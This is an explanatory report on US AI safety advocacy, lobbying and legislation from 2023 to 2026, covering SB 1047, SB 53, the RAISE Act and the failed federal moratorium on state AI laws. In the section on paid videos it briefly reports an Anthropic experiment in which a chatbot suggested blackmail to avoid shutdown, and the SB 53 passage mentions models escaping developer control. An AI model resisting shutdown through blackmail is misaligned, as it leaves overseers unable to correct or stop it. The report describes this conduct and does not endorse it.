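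OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency that could have stopped a model's release. SB 1047 would not have created such an agency. A company can consistently prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but Congress was not close to passing one, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for no binding rules for the time being. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got many of them, and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

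Democrats in Congress mattered more to the governor, Gavin Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill, as did Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Lofgren objected that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Critics of the pause letter had said much the same. It was unusual for members of Congress to urge a governor of their own party to veto a state bill, and advocates learned from it that they could not count on Democrats to support regulation.

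The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said it singled out the largest models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Nobody outside his office can tell how much the letters from Washington influenced him. Green-Lowe thought the letters showed why advocates should concentrate on Congress. A federal statute can override a state law, and federal politicians can pressure a governor, while Congress seldom repeals its own laws.

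Revanur drew nearly the opposite lesson. She told 80,000 Hours that the failed bill had built the coalition and working relationships that made its successor, SB 53, possible, though she conceded that growing nervousness about AI in Sacramento had also helped. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li. Their report recommended that companies disclose more about safety and that the law protect whistleblowers, and these ideas became the core of SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and covers models that a company uses only internally, a provision that Encode fought to keep. It leaves out the vetoed bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

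During the final negotiations over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI while he was having dinner at home. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode and Musk were working together. OpenAI described the subpoena as routine, but Encode saw it as a threat to its private conversations with legislators. Revanur nevertheless said publicly that OpenAI's concerns about collusion were reasonable. She later explained that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state where Encode backed a bill, and could not risk making an enemy of the company.

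### How large the lobbying became

OpenAI at first relied on Altman's visits and testimony, then hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023. The figures below come from federal disclosures. The Center for AI Policy and Green-Lowe collected the company figures, which cover lobbying on every subject, including tax and trade.

| Organisation | Period | Lobbying expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Encode (probably) | Second quarter of 2025 | $50,000 |
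| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Third quarter of 2024 | $230,000 |
| OpenAI | 2023 | $380,000 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.13 million |
| Microsoft | 2023 and 2024 together | $19.5 million |
| Meta | 2024 | $24 million |

At its rate in that quarter, ARI would have spent $920,000 in a year, not far below OpenAI. ARI was an exception. Groups concerned with AI risk, civil rights and similar causes typically report sums in the low six figures or less, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, reports that eleven of the older technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

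The fullest count of AI lobbyists is *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), published by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation. It is based on a search of House disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. The number of lobbyists working on these subjects rose from 1,332 in 2022, about 10% of all federal lobbyists, to 3,570 in 2025, or 26%. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000 over the same period. Of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or business associations. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, Andreessen Horowitz 42 and IBM 41.

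These numbers overstate the opposition that the AI safety community faced. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on hospital payments counts the same as one who fought licensing full-time. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 of the lobbyists, and the American Hospital Association had 28. Businesses also want different things. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members fear that AI will copy their music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Public Citizen counts such a group as corporate, though CAIP had treated it as a possible ally.

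The count is still a useful guide to what congressional aides hear. Businesses accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings that Tanglis and O'Grady counted. Unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the other 18%, and few of them were mainly worried about catastrophe. CAIP had two lobbyists to cover all of Congress.

### CAIP closes, and donors argue about advocacy

In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. Its income had fallen by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and several others had declined to fund it, as had the blogger Scott Alexander, who had warned in 2022 against antagonising AI companies. Some told Green-Lowe that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had better uses for the money, or had heard from third parties that CAIP was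 not worth funding. CAIP closed later that year.

Green-Lowe turned the appeal into a series of essays arguing that donors had their priorities backwards. He estimated that American AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate. In his view, the main problem was that companies profit from releasing a model early while other people bear much of the risk. He argued that researchers had already explained this well enough and that changing it would take political force. He also thought the average congressional aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so even excellent research would go unread unless somebody brought it to the office and explained it.

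A former colleague guessed that around 2.5% of spending on AI safety, or about $20 million of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy, though he warned that many grants are private and the true share could be several times higher. More than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, and none trained them to be advocates. Tax law explains part of the gap. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible, and many foundations can't or won't make them.

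Some donors doubted that anyone knew which laws to ask for. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that experts did not even agree on whether faster AI progress was good or bad. By 2023 he had a list of policies he tentatively favoured. Green-Lowe thought the time for being tentative had passed, and that if a billion-dollar model might be dangerous, its developer should have to check with an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing it. This is a persuasive case for some kind of check, but a much weaker one for CAIP's own bill. The bill's emergency powers and its power to block a release would be dangerous in the wrong hands. They would also be hard to take back, since Congress on average fully repeals less than one law in each two-year term.

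The fear of backlash was more specific in 2025 than in Karnofsky's day. Some people in the community believed that advocates had turned previously neutral Republicans against the cause by working so closely with the Biden administration. Green-Lowe partly agreed. He thought it had been careless to push for an executive order that no Republican had endorsed, especially one that would do so little to reduce the danger. He proposed more advocacy, with sponsors from both parties. The Republican aides he met in 2025 did not seem hostile to reducing catastrophic risk, and were waiting to hear the new administration's position. AI would probably have become a partisan issue even if the advocates had not lobbied.

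CAIP's record was the hardest thing to defend. Its best evidence was that aides kept inviting it back and three offices used its edits, but naming the offices would have broken their confidence, so donors had to take its word. The former colleague admitted nobody really knew what the group had achieved. He thought it had hired too fast and put people in unsuitable jobs, and that two of its founding members had left early amid disagreements about direction. People who knew the funders told him the money stopped because of these failings, more than any dislike of advocacy.

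The funders' other choices support that explanation to some extent. Open Philanthropy refused to fund CAIP but helped fund ARI, which lobbies full-time, so it cannot have objected to lobbying itself. It may have thought ARI was better run, or preferred a group that talked less about extinction. Others suspected that donors wanted to avoid more coverage like Politico's in 2023, or that some had financial or personal ties to AI companies and did not want to fund those companies' opponents. Tallinn does not fit the last theory, since he held a stake in Anthropic and still gave money to CAIP.

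Green-Lowe never expected Congress to pass his bill soon. He wanted the right people to know it already when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress want to act, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did before the Patriot Act. The lack of a law by 2025 is therefore little evidence that his strategy failed, but donors also had no way to tell whether it was working. The strategy depended on CAIP still existing when Congress was ready to act. One of the former colleague's last jobs there was to compile its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start again.

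## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he immediately revoked Biden's executive order, which contained the only binding federal rules on frontier AI. In his own order three days later, he told agencies to undo anything they had done under Biden's order that held the industry back, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

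Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach on 11 February at an international summit in Paris. Britain had held the first of these meetings in 2023 as a summit on AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that when a large company asks for safety regulation, officials should consider whether the regulation would benefit the public or the company. Hawley and Marcus had raised the same suspicion when Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

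Most of the administration's AI policy that year aimed at faster growth. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) lists the AI Action Plan of July and the Genesis Mission of November, a programme to use AI in federal scientific research. The Action Plan called for the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to examine frontier models for national security risks, but it put no new duties on their developers. The states were passing dozens of binding AI laws, and companies and legislators who wanted light regulation set out to stop them.

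### A ban inside a budget bill

In mid-May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to Trump's tax and spending bill. The original text, quoted by the Center for American Progress, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The committee approved its part of the bill 29 to 24, along party lines, The National Law Review reported. States could still have passed AI laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

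The moratorium's supporters chose this bill because the Senate could pass it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority for tax and spending measures. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed no Democratic votes. A separate bill banning state AI laws would have needed 60 votes.

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes late changes that exempted state laws imposing criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer groups and would protect laws against child sexual abuse material. Cantwell pointed out that victims of sexual deepfakes could still lose the right to sue under state law. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose vote could have defeated the bill, said in June that she had voted for it without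 knowing about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no.

In the Senate, the moratorium was subject to the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions out of reconciliation bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions qualify. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal money. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that his new text offered $500 million for AI infrastructure, through an existing broadband programme, to states that paused their AI rules.

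The broadband programme was worth $42.45 billion, and the new text did not clearly separate that money from the extra $500 million. In a legal memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that courts would most likely apply the condition to all of it. Divided equally among 50 states, the whole programme came to about $850 million each, while the new money came to only $10 million each, which California or New York could easily have turned down. The parliamentarian allowed the provision only if the condition covered just the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Her ruling kept the moratorium in the bill but made it a much weaker threat. Cantwell still feared that the Commerce Secretary, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could press states to accept the new money and its condition.

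### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the ban had a serious argument about compliance costs. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration. These laws may define AI differently, require different documents and set different deadlines. A company with five employees has to read the same laws as Google, with far less revenue to pay for lawyers. A network of start-ups called the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry" in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, published by Cruz's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Altman also told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules.

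State laws also affect people in other states. Building one model for California and another for Ohio would be expensive, so the strictest large state may set the rules for people who cannot vote there. The Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution puts the federal government in charge of interstate commerce. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately.

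Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had called licensing the wrong path, wanted Congress to act on AI before state legislators grew attached to their own AI laws. He blamed the failure of a federal privacy law the year before on their attachment to their own versions.

Supporters of the ban also cited competition with China. Doug Kelly of the Meta-backed American Edge Project said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the United States in that race. Anyone who thinks the leading country will gain a lasting military advantage has reason to worry about even a short delay.

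Most of these points support a national standard, which the moratorium did not contain. In a May letter quoted by StateScoop, state attorneys general objected that the bill had no rules "to replace or supplement" the state laws. Supporters said the moratorium would give Congress time to write such rules. But Congress had spent years failing to pass a general privacy law, and companies that no longer faced state laws would have had less reason to accept a federal one. Obernolte's privacy example also helps his opponents, because if Congress had banned state privacy laws while it debated its own, Americans would have had neither state privacy laws nor a general federal one.

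The argument about costs is strongest for small companies and broad laws, such as Colorado's rules on discrimination by automated systems. It is weaker for laws on catastrophic risk, which can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The argument about China depends on how much state laws slow the leading companies, and the ban's supporters made claims about this but gave no estimate. Not everyone in the industry wanted the ban. Amodei argued in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt and that Congress should instead require all frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks.

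### The opposition

Many of the ban's opponents were state politicians who stood to lose power. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it from Trump's budget bill. Their letter (2025) praised the bill as a whole and objected to only "one small portion of it". Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists signatories from Alaska to South Carolina. Forty state attorneys general also opposed the ban. So did about 260 state legislators from all 50 states, split roughly evenly between the parties, according to The Deep Dive's *State Lawmakers Push Back on Trump AI Regulation Ban*.

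In Texas, Cruz's state, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law. Republican state senator Angela Paxton told The Texas Tribune (2025) that Cruz's provision was "federal overreach" that would stop Texas from protecting children against deepfake pornography.

Parents and child-safety groups argued that states were the only governments acting on chatbots. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Musicians wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which lets people sue over AI imitations of their voices. A dockworkers' union feared losing state protections against automation. Cantwell found that the ban might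 also have cancelled laws on automated telemarketing calls, including one that Arkansas passed in 1981.

Conservatives who distrust the technology companies gave the opposition its Republican votes. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said the provision could let those companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, Hawley promised to strip it from the bill. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed it. In *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, published on Fox News' website, Cochrane (2025) defended the states' right to enforce "commonsense safeguards".

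Groups concerned with catastrophic risk also opposed the ban, though they often used arguments that other opponents were making. The lobbying group ARI told legislators that the ban would violate states' rights and weaken consumer protection. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas-based nonprofit, talked about the danger more directly. It planned advertisements on Newsmax and Fox News' streaming service to remind conservatives in Washington of warnings from their own politicians, including Cruz, about AI surpassing humans and "going rogue".

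### The failed compromise and the vote

Cruz tried to save the moratorium by satisfying Blackburn. On 29 June they agreed to shorten it from ten years to five and to exempt general laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Cruz said Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

The exemption protected these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the text quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. A law against AI copies of singers' voices burdens AI more than other technology, because its purpose is to stop those copies. A company could therefore argue in court that the exemption did not cover the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to protect. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the amendment probably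 failed to protect the laws its drafters had in mind. More than 130 organisations made a similar objection in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, and ARI mentioned the ELVIS Act by name.

Defenders of the deal included the R Street Institute, whose *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* pointed out that states would keep a broad set of general laws, including those on civil rights, deceptive business practices and product recalls. That answered the claim that the ban would leave people with no protection. But the deal did little for laws written specifically for AI, and the words "undue or disproportionate" would have left much room for legal dispute.

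Blackburn withdrew on the evening of 30 June and joined Cantwell to propose removing the provision altogether. The operative text of their amendment is "Strike section 40012". The Senate adopted it by 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists this as vote number 363. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep the moratorium. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

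### What the senators were voting for

The amendment that the Senate passed 99 to 1 stopped Congress from penalising states for having AI laws, but did not itself regulate anything. People who favour AI regulation often cite the vote as a sign that Congress agrees with them, though senators had very different reasons for supporting the amendment.

The margin also exaggerates the opposition. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the provision, they needed four Republicans for a majority, and Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson had all spoken against it. When Blackburn made her deal with Cruz, the result became uncertain. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had kept to it. Jim Steyer, who runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, said that only hours before the vote it had looked as if the ban might survive. Once Blackburn abandoned the deal, Cruz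 had probably lost, and he withdrew the compromise and voted for removal himself. Other Republicans who liked the idea of a moratorium had nothing to gain by defending it against their own governors.

Some opponents wanted preemption on better terms. Senator Marsha Blackburn said Congress should not block the states "until" it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Lindsey Graham, who had favoured licensing in 2023, told Privacy Daily that he accepted the need for uniform rules but worried about copyright (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). Cantwell welcomed the vote partly because it left room for a national framework.

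Catastrophic risk played little visible part in the decision. The Republican dissenters gave deepfakes, jobs and states' rights as their reasons, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, said in his office's *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025) that Congress had refused to "sell out our kids and local communities". Cantwell's four-page summary of threatened state laws covers discrimination, privacy, sexual images, political advertising and government use of AI. It includes no law on catastrophic risk because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and no state had yet enacted such a law.

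The vote is better evidence that AI safety groups could win as part of a large coalition than that the Senate shared their main concern. Some senators may have had larger dangers in mind without mentioning them, and Greene wrote after the vote that "humans are safe for now". The groups still gained a great deal from the vote, because two states were about to pass the kind of law they wanted.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

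California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December, are the first American laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Alex Bores, an assemblyman who later ran for Congress, wrote the RAISE Act, and New York's legislature passed it in June, while the U.S. Senate was arguing over the moratorium. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

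| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same |
| What they must publish | A plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model | A similar safety plan |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
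| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. It gives the state no power to block a release and sets no minimum level of safety. A developer must follow its published plan but largely decides what the plan contains. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the law relies mostly on publicity.

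These laws weaken the patchwork argument, at least for frontier AI, because their requirements are similar and they impose little on start-ups. Supporters of preemption can reply that a third state could still pass a quite different law, and that two states should not set national policy on a technology that affects national security.

### The defence bill and Trump's order

House Republicans kept pursuing the ban after July. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the committee where it began, promised "We're still gonna work it" (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*). In September, Baumgartner's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) proposed a temporary moratorium as a separate bill. In November, House leaders tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill.

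This time Trump publicly urged Congress to act, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported. The defence bill was also not subject to the Byrd Rule, so the ban did not have to be disguised as a spending condition. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats even if every Republican agreed. On 25 November a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general sent a letter opposing the plan, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). A day later, members of Congress expressed "strong opposition" in a letter to the leaders of both chambers, published by Representative Matsui's office (2025). In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans would look for another bill to carry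 the ban, and the final defence act contained no moratorium.

Trump then acted without Congress. The order he signed on 11 December, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and argues that 50 sets of rules hurt start-ups and American chances in the AI race. A president cannot cancel state laws, so the order told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

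- The Attorney General was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It would then withhold some broadband money from the states on that list, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on states not passing or enforcing such laws.
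- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

With the broadband threat, the administration tried to do by executive action what Cruz had failed to do by statute. The threat covered only money left over after states had paid for their networks, so less was at stake than the $42 billion that had alarmed states in June. The task force also had a difficult legal argument to make. The administration claimed in the order that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond their borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales, even though the law imposed costs on farmers in other states. Congress has much clearer authority to override state laws, so the administration still needed it.

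The one example the order names is Colorado's discrimination law, which it says could force models to give false answers. The order does not mention SB 53 or catastrophic risk, but it directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure duties. The proposed federal standard could in principle have imposed similar duties nationwide, but the order required only a decision on whether to adopt one.

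Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety, most aspects of data centres and state governments' own use of AI. This offered something to several of the groups that had defeated the moratorium. The list did not include laws against catastrophic risk, although it left room for additions. If Congress accepted those terms, AI safety groups could lose many of the partners who had joined them against the moratorium that summer.

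### The White House framework of March 2026

The advisers published their nonbinding recommendations on 20 March 2026. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) describes a four-page document with 27 recommendations by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They asked Congress to override state laws and rely on existing agencies rather than create the new regulator that Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted in 2023. They also warned against vague standards and open-ended liability, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino's *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

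The framework asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). Very similar wording had helped to wreck the Blackburn-Cruz deal. Legislators who want different things can all support such a phrase until someone has to decide which laws it covers.

Blackburn had published her own draft two days earlier. It also combined preemption with many federal rules, consistent with her position in July 2025. Alston & Bird found that it generally followed the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. The draft would also have repealed Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had said during the moratorium fight that Congress should not give technology companies "blanket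 immunity". She later joined Obernolte in drafting a bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

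## Coalitions, public campaigns and their disputes, 2023 to 2026

The alliance that defeated the moratorium in July 2025 agreed on what it wanted to stop. To pass a law against catastrophic risk, advocates would have to make politicians care about the subject. Early that year Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, had explained why so few did. The public supported safety rules but gave them very low priority, and neither party had adopted AI safety as a cause. Experts had also lost the advantage they had in 2023, when officials knew that they did not understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. By 2025 officials had their own opinions and could easily look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

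Many advocates concluded that they needed public support and would have to work with people who disliked AI for other reasons. A few had been trying to reach the public since 2023, on a very small scale.

### Protests

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and relies mostly on volunteers and donations. It wants a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced general-purpose AI, and hopes to build a constituency large enough to make governments agree to one. Its American branch, which Holly Elmore founded, welcomes anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reason. Felix de Simone, an organiser there who used to work on environmental policy, said the climate movement had taught him not to trust industry. He complained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that some in the AI safety community still thought of certain AI companies as the good guys. Scott Alexander had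 defended the community's friendly relations with AI companies in 2022.

Few people came to the protests. Elmore said that those who really understood the issue "tend to not like protesting". About 300 people joined PauseAI's London march in February 2026, its largest until then. A month later, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a protest in San Francisco by another group, Stop the AI Race, which wanted the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if everyone else did. Most of the protesters were men and nearly all were white, Transformer reported, and one of their signs read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 because he thought companies could ignore a one-day protest. These actions won press coverage, but no company is known to have changed its plans because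 of them.

The protesters also had to answer for people they did not control. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server and written online about extinction. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers". Transformer replied that decades of warnings about climate change had not led to many attacks on oil executives, and that a movement gives angry people something better to do. That may be true in general, but it does not help an organiser deal with one unstable follower. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction"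 to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording.

### A bestseller and a call for a ban

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a commercial publisher. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that governments must therefore prevent anyone from trying. The book became a bestseller, and Soares toured to promote it. In 2008 Yudkowsky had thought that strategies requiring mass support were usually less promising than those requiring a small, capable group.

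The authors also met at least one senator, the Vermont independent Bernie Sanders, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February 2026, and he later warned publicly about superhuman AI. Months after the book's publication, however, little more than 1,000 people had signed up for a march on Washington named after it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published the shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, signed this one too. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has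 advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 members of the public added their names.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign this statement, which would have ended their main project. All three had signed the 2023 sentence, but it committed them to nothing. The institute had traded the industry's support for the support of people with large followings among conservatives, progressives and churchgoers. It took the same approach in 2026 with a declaration of shared priorities, such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Labour unions and a conservative think tank endorsed it. Sanders later proposed a law to ban superintelligence, but he had several other reasons to do so, and nobody can say how much the statement influenced him.

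### Paying for videos

For about a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. In 2025 some groups began paying people who make online videos. The Future of Life Institute opened a digital media accelerator and said on its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. It had funded 30 projects by spring 2026.

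ControlAI, the British group that had lobbied Congress on deepfakes, sponsored established YouTube channels with a message much closer to its main concern than deepfakes were. It warns the public that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that nobody anywhere should be allowed to create it. The videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million.

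The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trained about a dozen experienced creators and required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Some brought audiences that the AI safety community had never had. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and lived for years in London, mostly discusses AI and work, and about 70% of her TikTok followers are women.

These figures measure attention, and none of the groups has published evidence that the videos changed many minds. Hank Green, the face of SciShow, accepted ControlAI's money for an episode but still said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Competition for views also rewards the most frightening version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. After it flopped, he found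 a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him put "murder" in the title instead, and it reached 10 million views. Viewers who learn about AI from videos like this may not hear that most AI experts, according to the Inquirer, saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

### Humans First and the conservative campaign

In March 2026 dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall under the name Humans First. The group had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and it wanted to show that AI was too important for party politics. Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, came from the populist right. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group.

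A month later it dropped that idea and became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the joint project was a great idea in theory, but that left and right work in completely different ways and don't even share a vocabulary. She had become interested in the subject through stories of chatbots manipulating children and of adults who took their own lives with help from AI.

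Her group's first large effort was a letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before release. More than 60 of his supporters, including Bannon, signed it on 18 May. The request went further than those of most AI safety lobbyists and was close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 and Republicans in Congress later rejected. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models. The timing suggests the letter may have had some influence, but no public evidence shows that it caused this.

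Other groups were also courting conservatives. In March, several conservative organisations formed an alliance on AI to put "children, workers, and creators" first, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. In July, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that Anthropic helps to fund, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's accelerator, at $100,000 a month, would take more than 12 years to spend that much.

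### Data centres

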